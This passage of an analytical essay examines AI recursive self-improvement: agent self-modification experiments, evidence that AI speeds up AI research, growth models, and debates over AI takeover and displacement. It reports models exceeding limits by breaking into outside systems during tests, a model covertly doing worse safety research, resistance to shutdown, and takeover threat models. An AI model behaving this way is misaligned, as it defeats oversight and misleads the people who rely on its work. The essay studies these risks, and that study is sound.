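The notes method had the highest accuracy in three comparisons and tied for the highest in the fourth. On average, it used 66–71% fewer tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) than each of the elaborate methods. Verification made up 75–94% of the elaborate methods' improvement costs. In one comparison, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to recheck old versions of its agent and 182 million to do the 89 tasks.

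One of the elaborate methods, RRSI, includes safeguards against changes that help only on particular tests. Huxiu reports that in an earlier experiment it outscored a version without these safeguards by up to 6.0 points on the tasks it was optimised for and up to 4.3 on others. That comparison doesn't show how much RRSI gains over an agent that never changes. Zhang, Li and Wang tested this in four comparisons, and RRSI scored between about 1 and 4.5 points higher than the unchanging agent in three and 4.5 lower in the fourth.

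These short sequences favour methods that use few tokens, because an improvement that needs a lot of checking may save more tokens than it used only after many tasks. Another method, Meta-Harness, used 578 million tokens on improvement in one comparison and then needed about 0.34 million fewer per task than the agent with notes. If that saving had continued and the checking had stopped, Meta-Harness would have recovered those tokens after about 1,700 tasks. A company with millions of users would reach that number quickly. The costs of verification therefore don't rule out recursive self-improvement, but they make it less likely that someone with little money could run a long series of careful improvements.

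### Flint and the training process

An AI that redesigned the training process could affect everything the next model learns. The company Recursive was founded to develop such AI. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* quotes the company as saying that self-improving AI is the fastest path to superintelligence. In October 2026, Recursive released Flint, a coding model small enough to run on a laptop.

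According to Recursive's *Introducing Flint*, "our small team of people and agents" built the model from scratch in under four months. The company's automated research system, the Eureka Machine, proposes ideas, carries them out, tests them and decides what to try next. It worked on nearly every part of the process:

- **Design:** It searched for an arrangement that would run fast on a laptop. Flint has 40 billion weights but uses only 2.5 billion for each token.
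- **Compression:** It found a way to store the weights with less precision that kept the average score within 0.7 points of the full version. The method needed almost half as many training steps as the company's usual one.
- **Speed:** It wrote new code to run Flint on Apple and Nvidia chips. Constantin (2026), in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*, reports Nvidia's finding that this code made the model 55% faster on its machines.

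Flint shows that automated research can contribute to a whole model, not just to a benchmark experiment. It doesn't show how much time the Eureka Machine saved, because that would require a similar team to build the same model without it. The Eureka Machine also improved Flint rather than itself, so it didn't complete a loop of self-improvement. Recursive calls Flint its "starting point" and says it wants a research process that gets better with each model it produces. A second model built faster or better because of the first would be much stronger evidence of such a process.

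Huxiu says OpenAI credits AI with improving chip designs by up to about 14% on a combined measure of power use, speed and size. Such gains could eventually help train better AI, but people and factories would still have to turn each design into working chips.

### Whether the improvement would continue

The experiments show that an AI can make useful changes to itself and that some of these changes also help with unfamiliar work. But people chose the goals, wrote the tests and decided which parts the system could change. An AI that does well under these conditions might not be able to choose what to work on without them. To make it better at science in general, for instance, people would first need a test of scientific ability that it couldn't game.

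*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that such a loop will level off if the set of changes the agent can reach stays fixed, because the agent will eventually run out of useful ones. Improvement can keep accelerating only if that set keeps growing. The paper suggests that rewriting the scaffold might enlarge the set even if the model's weights never change, because a new tool can make further tools possible. It proposes testing this hypothesis by holding the model fixed and varying only the scaffold.

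One ELITE run jumped early and then appears to level off, but this is hard to interpret. An agent that already solves 82% of the tasks can gain at most 18 more percentage points, however much it improves. It would take harder tasks and much longer runs to tell whether the agent has stopped improving or the test has become too easy. Longer runs would also show whether errors accumulate, since a worse version that gets a lucky score can become the basis for all later versions.

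These methods also create a problem for regulators. *Audit the Scaffold* points out that companies' safety frameworks schedule new assessments around training, so a scaffold that has changed since the last assessment might go unexamined. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a similar gap in its compute limits. Fan and colleagues' best sessions took a few hours on one chip. If that chip was an H100, three hours would be about 10¹⁹ operations, roughly a thousandth of what the draft lets anyone use for training without permission. The draft's controls on research might cover such work, but inspectors would have trouble finding it. How much a violator could achieve this way would depend mostly on how capable the original model was.

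## Observed speed of AI research, and whether it would run away

Most of the experiments so far gave an AI one part of itself to improve. AI companies work on every part at once, using both people and AI systems, so their records are better evidence of how fast AI could go from human level to far beyond it.

These records cover three things. Output is the amount of work done, measured for example in lines of code. Researcher productivity is how much faster people get useful work done with AI than without it. The pace of progress is how quickly new models improve. Output can rise much more than productivity if much of the extra work has little value. Productivity can rise more than the pace of progress, because progress also depends on how much compute researchers have.

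### Eight times as much code

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day to its codebase as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of this code, up from a few per cent in early 2025. Anthropic measured all this itself, and Fortune (2026) notes that it published the figures while preparing to sell shares to the public. Signs of rapid progress would appeal to investors. But Anthropic also wrote that eightfold is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, and that the world should have the option of pausing AI development.

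Code that works may still be unacceptable to the people who maintain the software. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, checked AI agents' code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. According to METR's *Notes*, maintainers would have rejected about half of them. Anthropic says that many of its staff considered Claude's code worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

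Anthropic also gives each new Claude model the small research task of speeding up a program that trains a small AI. The average speedup rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speedup. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the original program was.

In a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 improvements have made training 33 times faster. Once the easy improvements were gone, each further 1% took about 16 hours of human work, mostly spent on ideas that failed, according to a rough METR estimate reported by The Decoder. AI agents had made only small contributions.

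AI might do more for progress by choosing what to work on. Anthropic selected 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked Claude models what to do next. The models saw only the work up to that point. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% the previous November. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

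In another project, Claude agents designed all their own experiments on whether a weak AI can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible ones, while two people working for about a week closed 23%. But humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

### How much faster researchers work

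In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with its best model than they would have with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research took this to mean that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. Redwood considered it very unlikely that AI was this useful.

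People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a METR trial in early 2025, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but many programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The programmers AI helped most were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured speedup too low. In a later survey by METR (2026), people in technical jobs estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they remembered the first trial's results.

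METR has also criticised how Anthropic uses such surveys. In its review of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR also found that the staff survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. In an updated review that allowed for Anthropic's planned corrections, METR dropped its complaint about how the company presented its evidence but kept the one about its reasoning.

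Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated productivity from the code figure instead. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that code and everything else they do contribute equally to research. If they produce eight times as much code and the same amount of everything else, their productivity rises by a factor of

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

This result depends surprisingly little on how well code can replace other research work. If extra code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers will spend less time coding. To produce eight times as much code, they must then be coding extremely fast, which frees up a lot of time for the rest. If code can replace much of the other work, they will spend nearly all their time coding, so their coding speed must have risen by less. Kwa gets between 2.75 and 2.9 over a wide range of such assumptions, and between 2.3 and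 2.7 if AI helps mostly with unimportant code.

The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. In METR's early trial, programmers using AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for comparable jobs, and correcting for that would lower Kwa's estimate to about 2. Researchers may also write some programs simply because it has become easy and fun. Kwa settles on about 2.5, and says that colleagues disagree and that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

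If compute stays the same, a 2.5-fold gain in productivity makes research about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling its speed would take a 3.5-fold gain. These figures follow from a formula that Kwa cites from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

### Whether Anthropic's progress has doubled

The best outside evidence on the pace of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on test scores, compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown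 calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. METR also depends on those companies for access.

METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score on the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

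The interval doesn't cover all the uncertainty. Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR judged that the pace of progress had roughly doubled but said it would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that unreleased models affect the result. Someone who saw only Anthropic's released models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at the old rate.

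METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI R&D automation, the use of AI systems to research and engineer new ones. It thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that METR sees no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year.

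The evidence about why scores rose is mostly secret. Anthropic removed the majority of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR, which had the right to disclose the removal, says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can check roughly how fast scores rose, but they have to trust METR's judgement about the cause.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told the public in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research. METR also read a confidential version, which put the central estimate of the speedup just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

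The figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Agents were too weak then to have caused that speedup. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so Anthropic may have had the same speedup later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this explanation some support. It found strong evidence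 of acceleration on three of four measures and credited it to reasoning models.

A single improvement in training should change the pace of progress once and then leave it steady, whereas AI that keeps getting better at research should keep raising the pace. One year of noisy scores is not enough to distinguish these explanations. METR's lower figure for all developers together fits nostalgebraist's account fairly well, but METR has seen evidence that nostalgebraist has not.

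Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the pace of AI progress. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.) Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. If compute still contributes one, doubling the total from two to four requires methods to contribute three. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding better methods, tripling the rate of discovery with the same experiments takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. With less demanding assumptions, Cotra gets a range of 4 to 9. She raises the estimate to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

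This is hard to reconcile with Kwa's estimate. On the same assumptions, a 2.5-fold gain in productivity would raise the contribution of methods to √2.5 ≈ 1.6 units and the total from 2 to 2.6, which would speed progress up by a factor of only about 1.3. Productivity may have risen enormously between July and October, Kwa's estimate may have been too low from the start, or much of the acceleration may have had causes besides AI.

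### What OpenAI and Google report

In October 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an AI that could work as a research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-November 2026, according to Way Into AI, OpenAI had rated its own GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement, which no released model had received before. In OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework, High meant a large gain in productivity, with the model helping each researcher about as much as a very good mid-career engineer working as an assistant. Only the next level, Critical, required a model that could do AI research without people, which would complete the loop of self-improvement.

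Data on the jobs that staff actually give to AI look less impressive. A common measure of an AI's ability is its task horizon, which is how long a person would take to do the tasks that the AI can complete at a given success rate. Anthropic reports that, at a 50% success rate, horizons on a standard set of software tasks have been doubling about every four months, from four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours two years later.

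*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such trends with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. Naam's ratios imply that AI could finish jobs of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with an 80% success rate. Benchmark scores for the same models suggest they could finish jobs 33 and 41 times as long. The length of job that AI could finish at OpenAI also grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend.

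Benchmarks favour tasks with clear answers, while real jobs depend on unwritten knowledge and changing goals, so we should expect some gap between the two. The internal figures could be too low if staff give AI jobs that nobody could finish. An agent that fails often could still speed up research a lot if its failures are easy to spot and use few resources. But an AI that reliably finishes only ten-minute jobs needs people to plan the rest, and a research process that needs people can't run much faster than they can direct it. Naam complains that Anthropic, which makes the strongest claims about acceleration, has not published comparable data.

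### When each improvement makes the next one faster

Even a real doubling in pace would not show that progress will continue to accelerate. Economists have a simple model of what that would take. Let A be the capability of AI systems, and suppose that they do all the research, so that research effort is proportional to A. Progress is proportional to effort raised to a power λ, which is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. Ideas also become harder to find as A rises, which divides progress by A^β. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to

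A^λ ÷ A^β = A^(λ−β).

Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The values in this table are illustrative and were not measured.

| λ | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.87 | 5.8 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 years |
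| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.15 | 20 years |

Ten doublings make the AI about a thousand times as capable. In the top row, any number of doublings would fit within 7.7 years. That is impossible, so the model must break down at some point.

Much depends on the length of the first doubling, which people who argue about λ and β often overlook. If it takes a month instead of a year, the bottom row reaches a thousandfold improvement in 20 months, even though progress slows throughout. If it takes ten years, the runaway in the top row takes 58 years. Whether returns diminish or accelerate therefore doesn't by itself determine how fast the transition is.

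Published estimates of the ratio λ/β fall on both sides of 1, the value that separates speeding up from slowing down. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden put it between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They relied partly on judgement because nobody has observed AI systems doing all the research.

The model also explains why a year of faster progress is weak evidence of a runaway. If AI multiplied research effort by ten and then gave no further boost, progress would jump and then gradually slow as the easy ideas ran out. Cotra likewise argues that AI must keep adding labour at a faster rate to hold progress at its new pace.

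### Experiments and chips

The basic model leaves out compute. Researchers need a lot of it to test their ideas, which is the main reason to doubt that software could improve by itself in a runaway loop. If research effort depends on labour and experiments with Greenblatt's exponents, and the number of experiments stays fixed, the return to better AI researchers falls from λ = 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33. With β still at 0.4, each doubling takes about 1.05 times as long as the last, so growth slows instead of running away as it did in the table with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4.

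Forethought, a research organisation, replies that better algorithms also let experiments use less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them. In this example, each doubling of A would need to allow only about 20% more experiments for growth to stop slowing. That is easy to achieve if small experiments are good enough, but much harder if the important discoveries show up only in very large runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for some of the biggest past improvements.

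We can't tell from the available data whether AI research would run away. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used figures from four AI companies to estimate how well labour can replace compute. Their basic model found that it can do so quite well. When they assumed that experiments must grow with the largest AI models, they found that extra researchers are of little use without extra compute. Research at a company with fixed hardware might therefore run away or hardly accelerate, depending on which estimate is right.

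Time is another obstacle, since training each new generation can take months. Forethought thinks that more efficient methods could shorten training too. An AI can also improve its scaffold or retrain only part of a model, but it may eventually run out of such improvements.

Compute need not stay fixed. Kwa says it is tripling every year, which on Greenblatt's formula multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year even if researchers get no better. This gives AI companies a source of growth without a software loop, but it depends on chip factories and power stations, which people build far more slowly than an AI can write code.

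Companies may run into more ordinary limits first. Anthropic found that people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it, so review became the bottleneck. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, shows how much the slow part of a job limits the overall speedup. If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast and people do the rest at the old speed, the whole job takes 0.08 + 0.2 = 0.28 of the original time, a speedup of about 3.6. Even infinitely fast AI could not raise the speedup above 5. To go beyond that, AI would have to take over the remaining 20%, which at Anthropic includes deciding which problems matter and which results to trust.

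### Thorstad's case for diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), argues that the growth Good imagined would have to be extremely fast for a long time, and that its defenders have given too little evidence for such an extraordinary claim. He points to bottlenecks, physical limits, and the increasing difficulty of finding good ideas. For example, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

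In the growth model, this example is evidence against his view. Transistor numbers doubled about 20 times over those four decades, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or only about four doublings. Each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of the result, so λ/β is about 5. If the number of researchers had doubled each time transistor numbers did, chip progress would have accelerated dramatically.

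Thorstad argues more convincingly that doubling the number of transistors on a chip does not make it twice as good at research. In chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in performance. If it took five doublings of chip performance to double a machine's ability to do research, a λ/β of 5 would be just enough to keep growth steady.

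That argument depends on the scale. In chess ratings, a 400-point lead means winning odds of about ten to one, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in the odds of winning. No scale for intelligence is obviously the right one. Whether AI would run away depends on how much each improvement adds to the ability to do AI research, which we can't learn from chess or chips. Thorstad is right that nobody has shown that growth would continue for long enough, but his examples don't show that it would stop near human level.

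### Whether an AI would agree to build its successor

The legal scholar Peter Salib raised a different objection in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, a paper that first circulated in 2023. An AI capable of designing a more powerful successor would face the same problem that people face now, since the successor might not share its goals and could replace it. A rational AI that could not solve this problem might therefore refuse to build a successor, even if it knew how.

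This could stop the loop when an AI can improve itself but can't yet make the result reliable. Anthropic also says its models might be wise enough to halt development if they had not solved the alignment problem.

The objection works only for an AI that has lasting goals, foresees the risk and is free to refuse. Today companies decide what to build, and they could use a model that does not object or divide the work among several models, each given only part of the plan. If one company's AI refused and a rival's AI agreed, the rival would get ahead, so AI systems could face the same competitive pressure as the companies that make them.

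An AI might also accept small changes more readily than a new successor, because changes to its scaffold leave its weights unchanged. A long series of small changes could still take it far from its original goals. Or the AI might find a way to trust its successor and have no reason to refuse. Salib gives a reason why self-improvement might pause, but relying on that pause would be unwise, because it requires an AI that can defy its makers and happens to do so in a way that helps them.

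### From human level to far beyond it

The measurements support the claim that AI speeds up AI research, but they aren't yet enough to estimate how fast AI would go from human level to far beyond it. Suppose this last stage would have taken ten years at Anthropic's pace before October 2025. At 1.4 times that pace it would take about seven years, and at twice the pace, five. If research started at twice the old pace and doubled in speed each time it made as much progress as used to take two years, the whole stage would take just under two years.

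That last case matches the naive extrapolation behind the most alarming forecasts, and no one has measured the repeated doubling it assumes. The data so far cover one change of pace at one company, where people still choose the problems. Human-level AI would by definition be able to do most of that choosing, so people would mostly stop limiting the speed of research, though chips and experiments would still limit it. Some further acceleration at that point is therefore quite likely, even if Thorstad is right about the longer run.

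Good's claim that human-level AI would soon surpass humans therefore looks more plausible than it did when he made it, but "soon" could still mean two years or ten. Under a ban, inspectors would have roughly that long to find an illegal project after it reached human level.

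## Reasons for expecting rapid and total displacement, and the replies

If inspectors failed to find an illegal project in those two to ten years, or if nobody had banned such projects, people would share the world with an AI far more capable than they are. According to the displacement claim, they would then lose control over their future quickly and completely. There are two different arguments for expecting this loss of control. In one, a superintelligence seizes power because people are in its way. In the other, people hand over their work and their decisions bit by bit, until nothing important depends on them.

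### A fast takeover, step by step

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make the best-known case for a fast takeover in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The title is their conclusion, on the condition that the builders use methods like today's. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) covers much of the same ground more briefly. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A superintelligence would think much faster than people and could run many copies of itself.
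2. People could not keep it confined and still use it for anything important.
3. Training would leave it with goals its developers did not intend.
4. Almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off.
5. It would win the resulting conflict, and everyone would die, either because it attacked them or because it used up what they live on.

The first four steps could all be true in a world with many AI systems of similar strength. Winning requires a single dominant AI, or a group that acts together, because other systems could otherwise resist. Extinction doesn't strictly require a winner, since an inconclusive war between AI systems could also kill everyone.

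### Speed, copies and locked rooms

MIRI suggests picturing a superintelligence as at least a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. Each week they would do about 200 years of thinking. In support, MIRI points out that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and that in about a year Go programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest.

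The figure of 10,000 is an assumption. One switch of a transistor does far less than one thought, and a large model needs billions of operations to produce a single word. The point about copies is better supported, because a human expert takes decades to train, while anyone with enough chips can start another copy of a trained model in minutes.

Vinge argued that nobody could confine a superhuman machine because it would think too fast. He compared its position to being locked in a house, with limited contact with the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. During one of their days you would have more than 2,700 years to think, and sooner or later you would come up with "helpful advice" that also happened to set you free. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed building rules into such machines instead of confining them. Vinge replied that rules strict enough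 to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competitors would favour the more dangerous kind.

In the story of the locked house, the prisoner has thousands of years alone between messages. Real developers could stop the machine whenever they weren't using it, or limit how long it worked on each answer, but these precautions would make it less useful. As MIRI observes, an AI buried deep underground with no connections would be harmless but also useless, and people build AI because they want it to affect the world. Confinement therefore depends mostly on how much usefulness developers will give up, and competition between them is a better reason for pessimism about that than the machine's speed.

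The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are much more optimistic. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that controlling AI without first aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthrough. If they are right, an AI with the wrong goals would be a nuisance that its owners could manage.

### Goals, and the means to reach them

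Developers train an AI until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals into it. MIRI argues that this selects for good behaviour without determining the reasons behind it, and compares it to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but it gave them a taste for sugar and fat instead of a wish to eat healthily. That taste led people to healthy food until they invented junk food. In the same way, an AI's real goals might lead to the intended behaviour during training but to different behaviour once it has new options.

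MIRI believes tests would not distinguish an AI with the right goals from one with the wrong goals, because the second would have good reason to behave well while people are watching and can still shut it down. The only conclusive test would be to give the AI real power, and nobody could repeat that test if it went badly.

The comparison with evolution leaves out some of the developers' advantages. Unlike evolution, developers can look inside the mind they are shaping and can stop halfway to change their method, though they can't yet do either very well. They also may not need perfect success, because an AI that cared imperfectly about most things people value but firmly about not killing them would still leave people alive. MIRI doubts that even this concern for human life would survive a large increase in intelligence. Nobody can check, because every model trained so far has been too weak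 to take over.

Even a harmless-sounding goal could cause trouble. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a goal-seeking system will tend to protect itself, acquire resources and keep its goals from being altered, unless its designers prevent this. Bostrom later used the term instrumental convergence for the general idea that very different final goals call for the same means. MIRI gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program that captures pieces because doing so helps it win, not because it hates them.

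Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, objects that Bostrom and Yudkowsky show that terrible outcomes are possible and then write as if they had shown them to be likely. Goertzel, who builds AI systems, also thinks the danger is specific to machines that maximise a reward, which is only one way to build an intelligent system. The philosopher Maarten Boudry similarly argues in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that instrumental convergence rests on disputed assumptions about how thinking and motivation are related.

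MIRI answers that solving long problems and pursuing goals are practically the same thing. An AI that gave up at the first obstacle could never finish a large engineering project, so companies that want such projects done will train AI to be persistent.

The instrumental convergence argument convincingly shows that almost any goal-seeking AI has some reason to protect itself while it pursues its goal, but it gives a strong reason for takeover only to AIs that have open-ended goals or expect people to get in their way. An AI whose goal is to finish a report by Friday might resist being switched off on Thursday, but it would gain nothing from holding power after the deadline. An AI that wants as much as possible of something can always use more resources, and so can one that wants to be completely certain of success.

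### How models behaved under test in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity skills test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers.

Anthropic then disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during similar tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

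OpenAI did report something like concealment in a different setting, where one of its models did worse work on some safety research without saying so. The drop in quality was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI granted that in many such cases an open refusal would arguably have been right. Its monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the company did not find the exact cause.

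These cases are strong evidence that developers cannot yet rely on isolation, instructions or monitoring. That counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that control is not particularly hard. All of these break-ins happened during testing, which also counts against their view that AI's risks arise when companies deploy it and not while they develop it.

The incidents are much weaker evidence about takeover. The agents used forbidden means to do well on tests people had set them. This is a mild form of what Omohundro predicted, but investigators described motives related to tasks and scores, not lasting power over people. People also noticed the break-ins and reconstructed much of what happened. The underperformance may matter more in the long run, because many researchers hope to use AI to solve alignment. A model that quietly did worse at that work could delay it for some time before anyone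 noticed.

### From thinking fast to acting fast

MIRI concedes that a civilisation thinking 10,000 times faster than ours would not develop technology 10,000 times faster, because experiments and construction take time. Similarly, a car 100 times faster would not make a shopping trip 100 times shorter. MIRI expects a superintelligence to reduce these delays by working like the designers of space probes, who plan carefully and run cheap simulations because real tests are slow. It also expects a superintelligence to use very small machinery, which can work and multiply faster than anything on a human scale.

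MIRI predicts that self-replicating machinery could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months through waste products and heat, a claim specific enough to check with rough arithmetic. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. To warm the planet by about 10°C through waste heat alone, an AI's industry would have to use very roughly 6,000 terawatts, or 300 times as much, and the oceans would delay much of the warming for years. Reaching that rate from today's level would take a little over eight doublings, or about four months if industry doubled every two weeks. At one doubling a year, which no large economy has ever achieved, it would take more than eight years.

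Nothing in physics rules out the faster rate, since some bacteria double in less than an hour. But nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw materials, and the prediction requires an AI to invent one and spread it across the planet. A superintelligence that attacked people directly wouldn't have to wait for the heat, but it would still need somebody to run the power stations and chip factories. Butler noticed in 1863 that machines could not reproduce without human labour. Until robots can do all of that work, an AI that killed everyone would itself soon break down.

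Narayanan and Kapoor make the most general argument against speed. They argue that before a more capable AI can affect society, somebody has to turn the model into a product, people have to learn to use it, and then organisations and laws have to change. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to take decades. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of the delay are well known. An AI that improved its own design would not remove any of these obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If so, an AI without robots would lose one of its more obvious ways of getting things done.

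The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest users determine how fast a technology spreads, not the most cautious ones. Hospitals have been slow to adopt AI officially, but one study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions. For a takeover, the users who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. The paper also disputes that learning about the real world has to be slow. Self-driving cars took two decades to develop, but some teenagers drive passably after 10 or 20 hours of practice, so the delay may come from how little today's systems learn from each hour of experience.

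The argument about slow adoption is persuasive for hospitals and air traffic control, but it is weak against a takeover, because an AI seizing power would not wait for organisations to adopt it. The physical obstacles are a better reply. They make a takeover within days look implausible as long as people still run the factories, power grids and weapons. If people had already put AI in charge of those, most of the slow work would be finished before the takeover began.

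Even a delay of a few years could matter. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Problem* objects that MIRI relies heavily on a very fast takeoff. If people had three years to work with nearly human-level AI before it became superintelligent, the commenter writes, it would be much harder to say whether a takeover was likely. In that time, researchers could study these systems and governments could respond to them. MIRI's partial reply is that even clear evidence of danger may not produce the political will to stop, especially once the economy depends on AI.

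### Rivals, defences and bargains

An AI that attacked people might also have to defeat other AI systems. The best open-weight model was recently six or seven months behind the best closed ones on tests of cyber skills. If a superintelligence did 200 years of thinking a week, a six-month lead would amount to about 5,000 years of thinking, and no follower could threaten it. If AI made research ten times as fast, the same lead would amount to five years of ordinary research. That is a serious advantage, but a rival with five-year-old weapons can still do a lot of damage. Whether a single AI could dominate the rest therefore depends heavily on how fast it could improve.

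Rival AI systems protect people only if some of them are on people's side. Systems with bad goals might prefer to divide the world between them, since a war would badly damage all of them. Defences built from many copies of one model are also vulnerable because every copy has the same flaws.

MIRI points out that a superintelligence could prepare many attacks at once and needs only one to succeed. But a failed attempt would expose the AI and might lead to the ban it wants to avoid. Suppose that a successful takeover gives the AI everything it wants (a value of 1), a failed one gives it nothing (0), and cooperating with people gives it a fraction C. Then it should attack only if its chance of success is greater than C. An AI that gets 90% of what it wants by cooperating needs a chance above 90%, while one that gets a thousandth of what it wants will attack if its chance is better than one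 in a thousand.

Giving an AI with the wrong goals part of what it wants may therefore make it less dangerous. This works best if the AI's wants are modest. It works badly if the AI expects its chances to improve, because it can accept the bargain now and break it later. The AI would also have to believe that people would keep their side of the bargain, and people have made no such promise that an AI could enforce.

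### Competition among AI systems

Displacement could also happen more slowly, without a sudden jump in ability or an AI that wants power. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes a scenario that begins with many AI systems competing for work. Companies give them bigger tasks, drop human checks after months without a mistake, and eventually let them spend money and hire and fire staff. A company that refuses loses business to competitors that give their AI systems this control.

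Hendrycks argues that natural selection applies to AI systems because they meet its three conditions: they differ from one another, new versions resemble old ones, and some spread more than others. The systems that spread most may be those with the weakest ethical constraints. An AI told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it will sometimes earn more. Such selection can produce selfish behaviour even if no AI intends any harm.

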